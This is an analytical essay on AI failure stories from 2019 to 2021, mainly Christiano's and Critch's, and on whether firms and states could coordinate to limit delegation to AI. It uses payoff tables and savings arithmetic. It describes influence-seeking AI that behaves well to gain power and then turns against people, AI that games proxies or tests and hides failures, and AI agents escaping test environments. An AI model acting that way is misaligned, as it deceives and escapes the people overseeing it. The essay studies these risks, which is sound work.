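# What AI failure stories of 2019 to 2021 assume about the ability of firms and states to coordinate

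## The three accounts and what an agreement to limit delegation requires

Between 2019 and 2021, an article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, a post by Paul Christiano and a post by Andrew Critch described disasters in which firms and governments hand decisions to AI systems because they benefit from doing so. Anyone who holds back alone loses ground, and by the time the results are plainly bad, nobody can undo them. These accounts differ from the familiar picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system takes its makers by surprise and quickly overpowers everyone else. All three raise the question of what stops people from agreeing on a common limit if everybody would do better under one.

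Delegation means handing to AI systems decisions that people used to make or check. A bank that lets software approve loans without human review has delegated those decisions, and it would delegate much less if a loan officer read the software's advice and then decided. Coordination capacity is the ability of firms or states to reach and keep an agreement that each would break if acting alone. In a multipolar world, several comparably powerful actors or AI systems compete and none dominates.

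The word "alignment" has several meanings in this literature. Christiano defined intent alignment in his April 2018 post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, where an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns motive, not competence. An assistant who buys you apples because it believes you like them is aligned even if you prefer oranges. Christiano adds that an aligned system might build an unaligned one by mistake. The definition also doesn't cover how one operator's system affects another operator, so two rival firms could each own a perfectly aligned system and still be stuck in a race that neither wants.

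### Three kinds of text

The earliest account is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, which the national-security site Lawfare published on 11 February 2019. They observed that analysts tended to sort AI risks into misuse (somebody uses a system to do harm) and accidents (a system behaves in a way nobody intended). Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and they wanted to add a structural perspective. Structural risk has since become the name for risk that arises from the incentives and relations among actors, even competent and well-meaning ones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations, changing any single actor's behavior would barely change the level of risk.

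Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article classifies risks and gives advice about which experts to recruit and what to start thinking about. It contains little story beyond brief illustrations, such as nuclear rivals who feel pressed to strike first once AI makes their weapons easier to find. The article doesn't claim that states will fail to cooperate, so it would be unfair to fault it for not showing this, and it closes with cases in which nations did cooperate.

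Five weeks later, on 17 March, Paul Christiano (2019) published *What failure looks like*, a story in two parts, on the forum LessWrong. In Part I, machine learning makes society far better at achieving whatever it can measure. Companies, police forces and legislatures pursue proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure, such as reported crime for actual crime. The proxies stop matching the goals, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society at all. In Part II, training produces influence-seeking systems, which behave well because good behaviour gains them influence and stop when it no longer does. A shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, then sets off a cascade of automation failures from which humans cannot recover.

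The second ending is more violent than the wording suggests. Carl Shulman complained in the comments that readers did not realize that AI systems end up controlling the means of force. Christiano conceded a miscommunication about the end state, but stood by his image of military leaders issuing an order and nothing happening.

Christiano's story is conditional. *What failure looks like* presents its two problems as the most important ones "if we fail to solve intent alignment". The condition is easy to miss, and Wei Dai missed it in a comment on the post. He took "failure" to mean any failure to prevent AI risk, listed several scenarios the story left out, and worried that one vivid story would lead readers to overlook other dangers. Christiano replied that he was only trying to clarify what happens if intent alignment goes unsolved. He wanted a "business as usual" version so that people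 could separate objections to there being any risk from objections to aggravating factors like war or very sudden progress. Elsewhere in the thread, he said that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Speaking to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in December 2021, Christiano guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure already averages over the chance of success. If he knew that alignment would fail as badly as it could, he would put the loss close to 100%. So he doesn't need to argue in this post that alignment will fail. But he describes the society's attempts to respond and says that they fall short, so it is fair to ask him why, given that alignment has failed, the society in the story doesn't pull back in time.

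The third and longest account is *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted on 31 March 2021 by Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its main story, the Production Web, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies then trade and produce among themselves without human direction, until they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the much shorter Flash War, two countries each use AI to watch the other's arsenal and commit themselves to all-out retaliation, and a system malfunction starts a war.

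Critch tells four versions of the Production Web story. In the first, management automates first, and in the second, engineering does. In the third, banks and regulators adapt but still fall behind. In the fourth, the same events unfold within a couple of years among software organisations that trade in a digital currency. The Flash War also has two versions, one with humans in the loop and one without. Critch varies the stories to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), a social process that reaches the same outcome whichever actors carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. If competition to produce is a process of this kind, fixing one company or one AI system won't change the outcome.

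These are illustrative stories, and Critch is open about what he leaves out. A preface headed "Problems before solutions" explains that he thinks the problems are tractable but doesn't expect to convince anyone of it there. That excuses the missing remedy. It doesn't quite excuse the way he supports the engine of the plot, which is to suggest that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably find the market forces behind them realistic. That may well be so, but it is an appeal to the reader's sense of plausibility, and varying who automates first doesn't test it, since the competitive pressure is the one thing every version of the Production Web keeps. (Whether the machines in these stories are misaligned in the first place is something Christiano and Critch went on to dispute.)

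### Four conditions for an agreement

To compare texts this different it helps to break coordination capacity into parts. Suppose some firms or states are considering a common limit on delegation. For the limit to prevent the disaster, four things have to hold:

1. The parties see the danger, and see it as roughly the same danger.
2. Restraint costs each of them less than it is willing to bear.
3. Enough of them can strike an agreement, which means settling what counts as too much delegation and believing one another's promises.
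4. Somebody can enforce the agreement before delegation becomes irreversible.

None of the four authors sets out this list, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe come close. They write that norms and institutions for AI would need a sufficiently common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and the political means to punish violations credibly. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda that Dafoe wrote with colleagues from the AI company DeepMind, divides the subject differently, into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that overcome the temptation to renege, and building institutions.

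Neither list has a separate item for the burden of restraint or for the deadline, though both matter a good deal in these stories. An agreement can have a clear line, good monitoring and real penalties and still collapse because keeping it ruins the people who keep it. In the Production Web, humanity does finally understand what is going on, "with collective certainty" as Critch puts it, but by then the factories are too well defended and too bound up with basic needs for anyone to shut them down, so the first condition is met only after the fourth has failed.

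How fully each condition must be met depends on the others. If the parties give up little by showing restraint, a weak agreement is enough, and if enforcement is strong, they need not trust each other much. A small worked example shows these trade-offs exactly.

### Two firms, two games

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, examined when competing AI companies would keep up their spending on safety. The table applies their framework to the choice between restricting delegation and delegating freely, using payoffs invented for illustration. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

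| | B restricts | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B restricting. Askell and colleagues assume that a firm cooperates when the expected value of doing so is higher than that of defecting. For firm A:

- Restricting is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*.
- Delegating is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*.

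Delegating yields exactly 1 more than restricting, whatever *p* is. Trust therefore makes no difference to the choice, because a firm that is certain its rival will restrict has just as much reason to delegate as a firm that is certain it won't. B reasons the same way, so both delegate and each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had restricted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest case of a bargaining failure, which is an outcome that all parties consider worse than an agreement they could have made.

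Now change a single number. The firm that delegates while the other restricts gets 2.5 instead of 4.

| | B restricts | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A delegates | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Restricting is still worth 1 + 2*p*. Delegating is now worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*. Restricting is at least as good when

1 + 2*p* ≥ 2 + 0.5*p*, so 1.5*p* ≥ 1, so *p* ≥ 2/3.

If the chance that its rival will restrict delegation is 2/3, both choices are worth 7/3 and the firm is indifferent; above that it should restrict. A firm that puts the chance at 1/2 will delegate, for an expected payoff of 2.25 against 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together and are each tempted to settle for a hare. Mutual restraint is now stable, since a firm that expects restraint gets 3 by matching it and 2.5 by delegating. Mutual delegation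 is also stable, since a firm that expects delegation gets 2 by matching it and 1 by restricting.

In the first table, an agreement needs a penalty for breaking it, because each firm would break its promise even if it believed the other would keep its own. In the second, a believable promise is enough. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that any change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some changes that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

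A fine, liability for harm, or customers who avoid the firm that cheats could cut the 4 to 2.5. The figure might also have been 2.5 from the start. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, but they acknowledge that such advantages don't always exist and that latecomers sometimes do better.

Seeing the danger can have the same effect as a fine, because the payoffs are what the firms expect to get. That is also how mutual delegation can be "worth" 2 in a story that ends with everyone dead. If both firms in the first table come to believe that delegation by either will cause both a harm worth 1.5, the lone delegator expects 2.5, the lone restrainer −0.5, and two delegators 0.5 each. The same inequality again gives a threshold of 2/3. This works only if one firm's delegation is enough to cause the harm. If the harm is coming anyway because a hundred other firms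 have delegated, a firm can't avoid it by holding back, and it is in the prisoner's dilemma again however clearly it sees the danger.

The threshold is also sensitive to the lone delegator's payoff, *c*. With the other payoffs unchanged, a firm needs *p* of at least 1/(4 − *c*), which is about 91% when *c* is 2.9 and 50% when *c* is 2. Protecting a firm that restricts alone works as well as punishing one that delegates alone. With *c* at 2.5, raising the lone restrainer's payoff from 1 to 1.5 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Having more rivals makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a firm has five rivals, and a single delegator among them leaves it with the lone restrainer's payoff. If each rival restricts with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all five do so only 59% of the time, which is below the original 2/3 threshold. Each would have to restrict about 92% of the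 time to reach it.

A model in which two firms choose once is crude. Askell and colleagues admit that restraint comes in degrees, that a firm can defect without meaning to, and that it may be unclear whether anyone has broken the agreement. They think the one-shot model is too pessimistic, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward restraint and retaliate against cheating, which can give a prisoner's dilemma something like the payoffs of a stag hunt. But they note that very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a single round, with less reason to cooperate. The deadline in the fourth condition therefore leaves less time to enforce an agreement and also weakens the incentive to keep one.

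So the same rivalry can support pessimism or optimism, depending on payoffs and trust, and the stories contain less information about the payoffs than they seem to. In Critch's Production Web, companies that don't automate fall behind. In *What failure looks like*, states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Both describe a lone restrainer, who in both tables gets 1 instead of the 2 that joining in would bring. The tables differ in whether a firm still gains by delegating when its rivals have agreed not to. The opening of the Production Web suggests that it does, since the first companies adopt the software when hardly anyone else has it. But at that stage nobody in the story has noticed a danger or proposed a penalty, and Critch doesn't say how much a firm would gain by delegating alone once somebody had.

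## Whether decision-makers would see the danger in time

Firms and states can't agree on a limit until enough of them think they need one. Christiano and Critch both describe societies that reach this point late or not at all, but for different reasons, some of which have little to do with coordination.

### Measures that stop measuring

In the proxy story, Part I of *What failure looks like*, people judge how society is doing by the same figures that AI systems are working to improve, so the figures look good even when something is wrong. Law enforcement reduces complaints and raises people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures and coercing citizens. Investors who want to do something useful with their profits are surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have. Legislation gets better at seeming to solve problems, partly by making them harder to notice.

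In Christiano's story, people for a while notice when a proxy has drifted from what they want, improve it, and restrict the worst abuses. He thinks this repair work eventually becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand it to AI systems too, and those systems again pursue something easy to measure. After that, there may be no single point at which people generally agree that things have gone badly wrong. Many ordinary people vaguely sense it and push for reform, but in the wrong directions. Intellectual elites are divided for decent reasons. People really are getting richer, the loss of control looks much like corporate lobbying, and one can argue in good faith that the AI systems' purposes are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

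Christiano gave a more concrete version in the comments, in which developers train a system to take actions whose predicted results, shown on video, people would rate as acceptable. He thought such a system probably would avoid killing people, and that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Viewers could see the problem only if they understood facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension.

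The proxy story assumes that human judgement doesn't improve while everything around it does. One commenter objected that people with powerful AI would naturally use it to improve their own reasoning, and so expected even this part of the problem to be solved by default. Christiano similarly conceded that, among the cruder failures, most plausible ways for an AI system to corrupt its sensors pass through stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI could recognise. He expected that defence to break down eventually, but quite late. The proxy story can therefore hold even if people could have noticed the danger at some point, provided they lose that ability before they use it.

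How much time decision-makers have to see the danger may depend on what the machines replace. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, pointed out that most human institutions are at least somewhat interpretable, so officials who tamper with a measure tend to get caught, as happened with the police statistics system CompStat. He expected tampering by machine learning systems to be harder to catch. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that these systems are easier to inspect than humans, so replacing one worker at a time shouldn't matter much. He thought a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution was. Another commenter, Ofer, thought even one replacement could matter. It is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post than to ask a newspaper editor why an article is on the front page.

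### How fixing small failures can remove the warning

The society in Part II is better informed. Occasionally an automated company takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources when somebody tries to shut it down, and people come to understand in general terms why this happens. But they can't tell how large the risk to the whole system is. Since protection may be expensive, they may not respond until there is a warning shot, meaning a visible failure short of catastrophe that alerts people to a larger danger.

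Christiano then adds, in half a sentence, that a society good at dealing with small failures may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all. He doesn't spell out the mechanism, but it seems to run like this:

1. Some of the systems in use are influence-seeking. Now and then one of them misbehaves while people can still easily stop it.
2. The firm that runs it corrects the fault, tightens its tests and carries on.
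3. Failures that would have grown to a medium size if left alone no longer get the chance. The systems still in use are the ones that pass the tests, for whatever reason they pass them.
4. The safety record looks good, so firms and governments delegate more.
5. Eventually so much depends on these systems that people could not recover if many failed together. An influence-seeking system then has more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour, and the first large failure is one that nobody can reverse.

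Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 small faults appear each year, and one in a hundred would grow into a medium-sized failure if nobody fixed it. Without repairs, there would be ten such failures a year, which would be hard to ignore. If engineers find and fix 95% of the small faults, there would be one medium-sized failure every two years. But the repairs may not change how many systems would act against their owners if given a good enough opportunity.

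If the repairs in step 3 remove the underlying tendency, the quiet years are good news and nobody needs a warning shot. But those years would look the same if the repairs only taught systems to pass tests. Christiano gives a plausible reason to fear this, since giving more influence to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for gaining influence. His argument applies only if training produces influence-seeking systems, and he says he doesn't know how often it would. He also claims only that warning shots may not come, without estimating how likely that is.

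*How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?*, by Sammy Martin and Sam Clarke (2021), links to two posts that compare seven AI failure stories, partly by how "hackable" alignment is, meaning how far short-term, case-by-case fixes are enough to correct misbehaviour. If such fixes hardly worked, there might be so many warning shots that people would never build the dangerous systems, and if they always worked, there would be little to warn about. The bad case is the one in between, where the fixes work at first but later fail. Martin and Clarke thought there was a strong case that AI development was heading there without a breakthrough in technique.

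### How sure the parties have to be

A vague understanding of the danger may be no better than none. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, restraint could become worthwhile once both firms believed that delegation by either would harm both. Let *d* be the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by the probability of its happening. With *p* again the probability that the rival restricts:

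- Restricting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*).
- Delegating is worth (4 − *d*)*p* + (2 − *d*)(1 − *p*).

Restricting is at least as good when *dp* ≥ 1, that is, when *p* ≥ 1/*d*. If *d* is below 1, no amount of trust is enough to meet this condition.

Three firms could all truthfully say that they see a danger and still differ in how readily they would hold back, depending on how likely they think the harm is. If the harm is 10, a firm that thinks it 5% likely has an expected harm of 0.5 and delegates whatever its rival does. At 15%, the expected harm is 1.5, and the earlier threshold applies: the firm must be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. At 50%, it needs to be only 20% sure.

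Disagreement about the risk also makes coordination harder. If firm A puts the risk at 15% and firm B puts it at 5%, B will delegate, and if A knows this, it will delegate too, because its restraint alone would prevent nothing. An agreement can fail even if most of Christiano's divided elites are right, as long as one party whose restraint is needed remains unpersuaded.

### The meeting that nobody calls

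*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes Critch's story of the Production Web, in which prosperity hides the harm. The automated companies sell a wealth of goods very cheaply. Courts can't easily find them liable for anything, because antitrust policy in the story follows the consumer welfare standard, which tests whether consumers are worse off, and by that standard consumers are doing very well. The companies settle their trades in digital currencies, which leaves auditors no paper trail. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

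In the version where banks adapt, people do see more. Regulators demand regular reports on the companies' spending, how it relates to their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down. Governments find that this would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, and no shutdown occurs.

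The directors in the published story are bewildered, but in the comments Critch also described boards that know quite well what they are giving up. Christiano had asked why an AI chief executive aligned with its board wouldn't just explain the situation to the members. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. The AI might even warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would do this while wishing the others would stop.

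His fullest example of a danger that escapes notice also comes from the comments. Two cultures, A and B, have transformative AI, and both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture, A′, comes to favour efficient business practices over those values. Critch stipulates that the shift is too subtle for the leaders of A and B ever to hold a meeting to regulate A′. The subculture gradually gains advantages, each too small to trigger oversight, until it dominates A's public discussion and makes A more productive than B, for instance through fully automated companies. By the time A threatens B geopolitically, A's leaders have little power left to suppress A′, and B responds by letting a similar subculture grow at home.

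Critch assumes, without arguing for it, that the shifts are subtle enough to escape leaders' attention. Suppose each shift makes A 2% more productive and leaders would call a meeting over a change of 10%. No single shift would prompt a meeting, but five of them add up to slightly more than 10%, and a government that compared the present with a few years ago would notice. The example works only if leaders consider just the latest step. Governments often do this, but they could monitor change differently. B's leaders do eventually notice that A is overtaking them, but they see a rival to catch up with and miss the danger they share with A's leaders, which an agreement would have to be based on.

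### Not knowing, and knowing without being able to act

These stories mix the claim that people can't know that delegation is leading to disaster with the claim that they know, or know enough, but can't act together. Only the second is about coordination. If everyone trusts misleading figures, even perfectly trustworthy governments with excellent treaties would not prevent the disaster, and the remedy would be better measurement or AI systems that report honestly.

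Clarke separates the mechanisms that would keep a society in Christiano's first story stuck. The first three are short-term incentives and collective action problems, the capture of regulators by people who profit, and genuine ambiguity about whether the situation is bad. Two more, society's dependence on the systems and the systems' own opposition to change, explain how a temporary failure becomes permanent. Clarke illustrates collective action problems with predictive policing. A police chief may realise that a cheap algorithm is biased and still keep it, because dropping it would probably raise the department's reported crime rate and hurt the chief's career.

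Even so, Shah wasn't sure the example worked, because he couldn't tell whether people would, on reflection, prefer lower crime at lower cost with algorithmic bias or higher crime at higher cost with only human bias. Clarke accepted the point. The example was meant to show people trapped by their incentives, but it became one where informed people disagreed about whether there was a trap, much as Christiano's elites do.

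Clarke's example of the British colonisation of New Zealand, which Shah summarised, involves both a coordination problem and the difficulty of seeing the danger. Each Māori chief needed guns because the others had them, and trade with the British also left the Māori better off at first. A council of all the chiefs might have solved the arms problem, but only if its members had seen the danger despite the early benefits.

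In Christiano's first story, decision-makers mostly don't see the danger, with exceptions such as the states that slow down and fall behind. In his second story, people know the danger exists but not how big it is, and they delay because of what they would lose by acting. In Critch's published story, people mostly seem unaware of the danger until it is too late, while his comments describe boards that understand the trade-off but can't reach an agreement. The comments support his thesis about coordination better than the story does.

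### Honest advisers and nuclear near misses

Carl Shulman disputed the assumption that decision-makers would fail to see the danger in time. He argued that if AI systems are aligned with their users at least well enough not to lie blatantly about a coming extermination, superintelligent advisers will tell the major governments what unregulated AI or open conflict is likely to bring, including the deaths of the leaders themselves. Those governments already regulate companies and invade small countries over much smaller threats. He expected them to treat the threat more like nuclear war, which they have a direct interest in avoiding, than like climate change.

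Shulman's argument depends on the advisers being aligned. Christiano's stories begin after intent alignment has failed, so there the advisers may be part of the problem. The argument is strong against the Production Web, at least if Critch's systems serve their owners. Shulman doesn't claim that knowing the danger would be enough to make leaders coordinate. Even with aligned advisers, he wrote, the United States and China "might well wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks", although he thought they probably wouldn't.

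Another commenter proposed a case in which military AI systems commit their countries to hair-trigger retaliation and sincerely but wrongly tell their leaders that this is safe. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to systems so incompetent, since an AI that powerful should be able to forecast the risk. The commenter answered that leaders might see the systems outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume that they were just as good at judging this risk. Honest advice would not prevent that mistake, and leaders might have no good way to test the systems' competence before a war.

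In one of the posts linked from *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?*, Martin called it unrealistic to expect people to deploy transformative AI after many worsening warning shots. He compared this to an alternative history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where doing so offered a temporary advantage, and annihilated each other in the 1950s. He thought the many near misses of the Cold War were, paradoxically, a sign of strong pressure away from the worst outcomes.

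The paradox comes from Anders Sandberg, who described it in an interview with Robert Wiblin. If near misses easily turned into wars that killed everyone, most histories with many near misses would have no survivors, so survivors should expect to find few near misses in their past. As an invented example, suppose incidents arrive at random, averaging 20 over some period, and each has a probability *q* of ending all human life. Survivors would then remember 20(1 − *q*) incidents on average, which is 10 if *q* is one half and 19 if *q* is 5%. A long list of near misses is therefore evidence that *q* is low. Sandberg added that this effect should have been strongest when there were the most warheads. The record is roughly the opposite, with plenty of near misses at the height of the Cold War, which he found "weirdly reassuring".

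In *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) described two camps among people who work on existential risk. His own camp sees nuclear near misses, and practices such as building automatic retaliation systems, as proof that people can't be trusted with very dangerous technology. The other camp replies that what counts is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Shlegeris admitted that he would have lost money betting on whether nuclear weapons would be used. He thought he would have won most bets on whether governments would behave recklessly along the way, and he ended the post confused.

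The commenters then asked how much survivors can learn from having survived. One of them compared two hypotheses. If humans are competent, everyone survives with probability 70%, only 5% of people survive with probability 20%, and everyone dies with probability 10%. If humans are incompetent, the 70% and the 10% are swapped. Suppose the two hypotheses start at even odds and everyone survives. Under one rule of reasoning, which treats you as a random draw from whoever is alive in your world, the probability of competence rises only to about 52%. Under a rival rule, which gives more weight to worlds that contain more people, it rises to 87.5%. Philosophers haven't settled which rule is right. The dispute matters less for smaller disasters, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of witnesses. No man-made catastrophe of that size has happened.

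Martin's argument holds up reasonably well, but it covers only what people do after many worsening warnings. Christiano worries that such warnings may never arrive, so both could be right. The danger of nuclear weapons was also unusually easy to recognise, because the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the weapons did before any rival had them.

### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

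A disaster can kill many people without changing what governments do. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post, gives the example of COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, yet society has since done surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic. The post proposes that a warning shot will produce effective action on AI only if it happens early enough, makes a strong impression, and comes suddenly and unexpectedly. People also have to blame AI for it and conclude that they want less AI development rather than more. It helps if somebody already has a policy ready.

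The last condition about public reaction may be the hardest to meet. If somebody used AI to design a pandemic, governments would probably want AI to help find the cure, and they might never learn that AI was involved in causing it. Military successes with AI make other countries want the same technology. The post concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an appropriate response. It was written by supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development to argue against waiting, and its grades for each case are coarse judgements. Still, it considers whether people would respond appropriately to a warning shot, which Christiano left out when he wrote as if a clear one would settle the matter.

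Their recent examples are mostly break-ins by people using AI. In 2025 attackers used Anthropic's coding tool in a hacking operation, and an AI agent carried out most of it on its own before Anthropic partially disrupted it. A breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 also showed clear signs that AI coding agents were used. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, though nobody had confirmed that AI played a part when the post appeared. When Anthropic published its findings on the 2025 operation, it asked why anyone should go on developing such models and answered that the same abilities are crucial for defence. That may be correct, but it turns the warning into a reason to deploy more AI.

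Rival firms and governments also can't respond to an incident that only one company knows about. In the 2025 operation, the public learned of AI's role from the company whose model the attackers had used. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes, in discussing pandemics, that a provider may not have kept the relevant records and may prefer to conceal the misuse.

In 2026 there were also incidents in which AI agents under test reached systems outside the test. These come closer to what Christiano had in mind, because no outside attacker was directing the agents. Official inquiries followed, and in the same year there were pauses by individual companies and joint calls to slow down. Medium-sized warnings do sometimes come, then, and some people react to them. But the incidents also fit the earlier steps of Christiano's mechanism, in which developers find a fault, repair it and resume.

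What people can learn from such a failure depends on how well they understand the machine. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the comparison of Apollo 1, where a fire killed the whole crew. NASA's engineers were close enough to a working rocket to find out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven craft they later sent to land on the moon landed there. An inquiry into an AI incident can establish what the agents did and who knew about it. But a government deciding how much to give up for a common limit would also need an estimate of how many other systems would do the same when more depended on them. The people in Christiano's second story couldn't determine that number.

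## How much a firm loses by keeping humans in charge

A firm that sees the danger will still delegate decisions to AI if keeping humans in charge would put it out of business. Firms in Critch's Production Web face this choice because automated companies finish deals faster, handle more of them at once and negotiate more creatively. Critch doesn't say how large this advantage is. The size matters because a firm could keep human review if it lowered profit by 1%, but not if it drove away the firm's customers.

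### Do firms have to be efficient?

In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, one reviewer said that almost all of Critch's stories assume a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Real economies change more slowly. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that automates. The reviewer expected that more work on the stories could deal with most of these factors.

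This objection weakens Critch's timeline more than his claim about where automation leads. He doesn't need every company to automate, only enough of them to trade with one another and take business from the rest. Slow incumbents would only delay that, but the delay matters if an agreement has to be in force before delegation becomes irreversible. If large companies took fifteen years to do what the story fits into a few, governments would have about a decade longer to notice and respond.

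Critch's own view is also less absolute than his story. He mentions research showing that competition sometimes raises standards or pushes them towards the middle, and that its effects probably vary by industry. He adds that someone still has to work out how much competitive pressure would be tolerable in each.

In 2026, at least some companies responded to the cost of AI within months, though often by buying a less capable system. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports an analysis by OpenRouter, a startup that gives developers access to many models, of about 120,000 companies that use tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two suppliers fell from three quarters at the beginning of the year to roughly half in September. Many businesses had realised that they didn't need the most advanced model for most tasks, and some had turned to cheap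 Chinese ones.

That is only weak support for Critch. OpenRouter's customers are largely startups built around AI, the firms least likely to be sluggish. Switching suppliers is also much easier than removing the manager who checks the supplier's output. OpenAI says that 2.5 million businesses use its products, but a company that uses AI to draft emails counts the same as one that has handed its purchasing over to AI.

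### The alignment tax

Christiano calls what a firm gives up the alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time it loses by using an aligned system instead of the most competitive one. LessWrong's entry *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. If there is no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so a firm must choose between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, the truth is probably somewhere in between.

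Christiano used the idea in a 2019 talk, "Current work in AI alignment", and posted the slides as *AI alignment landscape*. He distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* summarises. One is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align. The other is to get people to accept it, by persuading individual firms or helping groups of them coordinate.

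Research that lowers the cost of an aligned system and an agreement that makes every firm pay that cost can substitute for each other. Suppose a firm takes in 100 a year and spends 95, leaving a profit of 5. If an aligned system costs it an extra 2, its profit falls to 3 and it can stay in business. If the system costs an extra 6, the firm loses 1 a year and eventually closes. Researchers could save it by bringing the extra cost down from 6 to 2. An agreement could also save it, because if all its competitors had to pay the same 6, they could all raise their prices and most of them would stay in business.

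Christiano's slide applies the tax only to alignment. A summarizer for the Alignment Newsletter noticed this and expected that coping with AI's effects on society would take extra work too. Much of Critch's worry is about those effects. The companies in his story give up human meetings and approval along with well-behaved software. A cheap method of alignment would save them the expense of keeping humans involved only if they trusted the software enough to run it unsupervised.

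### Christiano's savings calculation

In the comments, Christiano argued that the cost of preserving human values is tiny. He imagined a world where the average saving rate is 99% and someone who cares about more than accumulation saves only 95%. He wrote that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of the world would have fallen "by about half".

The loss is actually smaller than that if wealth grows in proportion to saving. Let *G* be the factor by which the economy grows, *a* the average saving rate and *s* one's own. The logarithm of total wealth rises by ln *G*, while the logarithm of one's own wealth rises by only (*s*/*a*) ln *G*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the factor by which one's share changes:

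share factor = exp(−ln *G* × (*a* − *s*)/*a*)

With *G* = 10,000, ln *G* is 9.21, and the factor is exp(−9.21 × 0.04/0.99), or about 0.69, so the share falls by about a third. The savings rate would have to be as low as about 91.5% for the share to fall by half. Correcting Christiano's slip therefore strengthens his argument.

The gap between the saving rates sits in an exponent, however, so a larger gap changes the picture quickly:

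| Own saving rate (average 99%) | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth | Growth of own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | about 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | about 4,300-fold |
| 80% | 17% | about 1,700-fold |
| 50% | 1% | about 100-fold |

Somebody who saves half their income ends up with a hundredth of their original share of wealth but is still a hundred times richer than before. Whether they have lost depends on what the others can do with their larger share. If property rights hold, the person who saves less can live very well. If the others can take land by force or outbid everyone for drinking water, relative wealth may decide who survives. Christiano similarly said that this kind of competition would most obviously do harm through war, or through a race into space while property rights were insecure. He added that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than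 differences in saving would move the other way.

The example is about saving, but the formula can be adapted to Critch's companies, which pull ahead by working faster. If keeping people in charge lowers a firm's growth rate by a fraction *d*, its share changes by the factor *G*^(−*d*). Over 10,000-fold growth, the firm loses about a third of its share if *d* is 4% and 99% if *d* is 50%. Christiano's conclusion follows if *d* is small. He believed it was, unless aligning one system with one user turned out to be hard.

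### Where the early advantage would come from

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried that, early on, actors who care only about gaining power might quickly outcompete everyone else.

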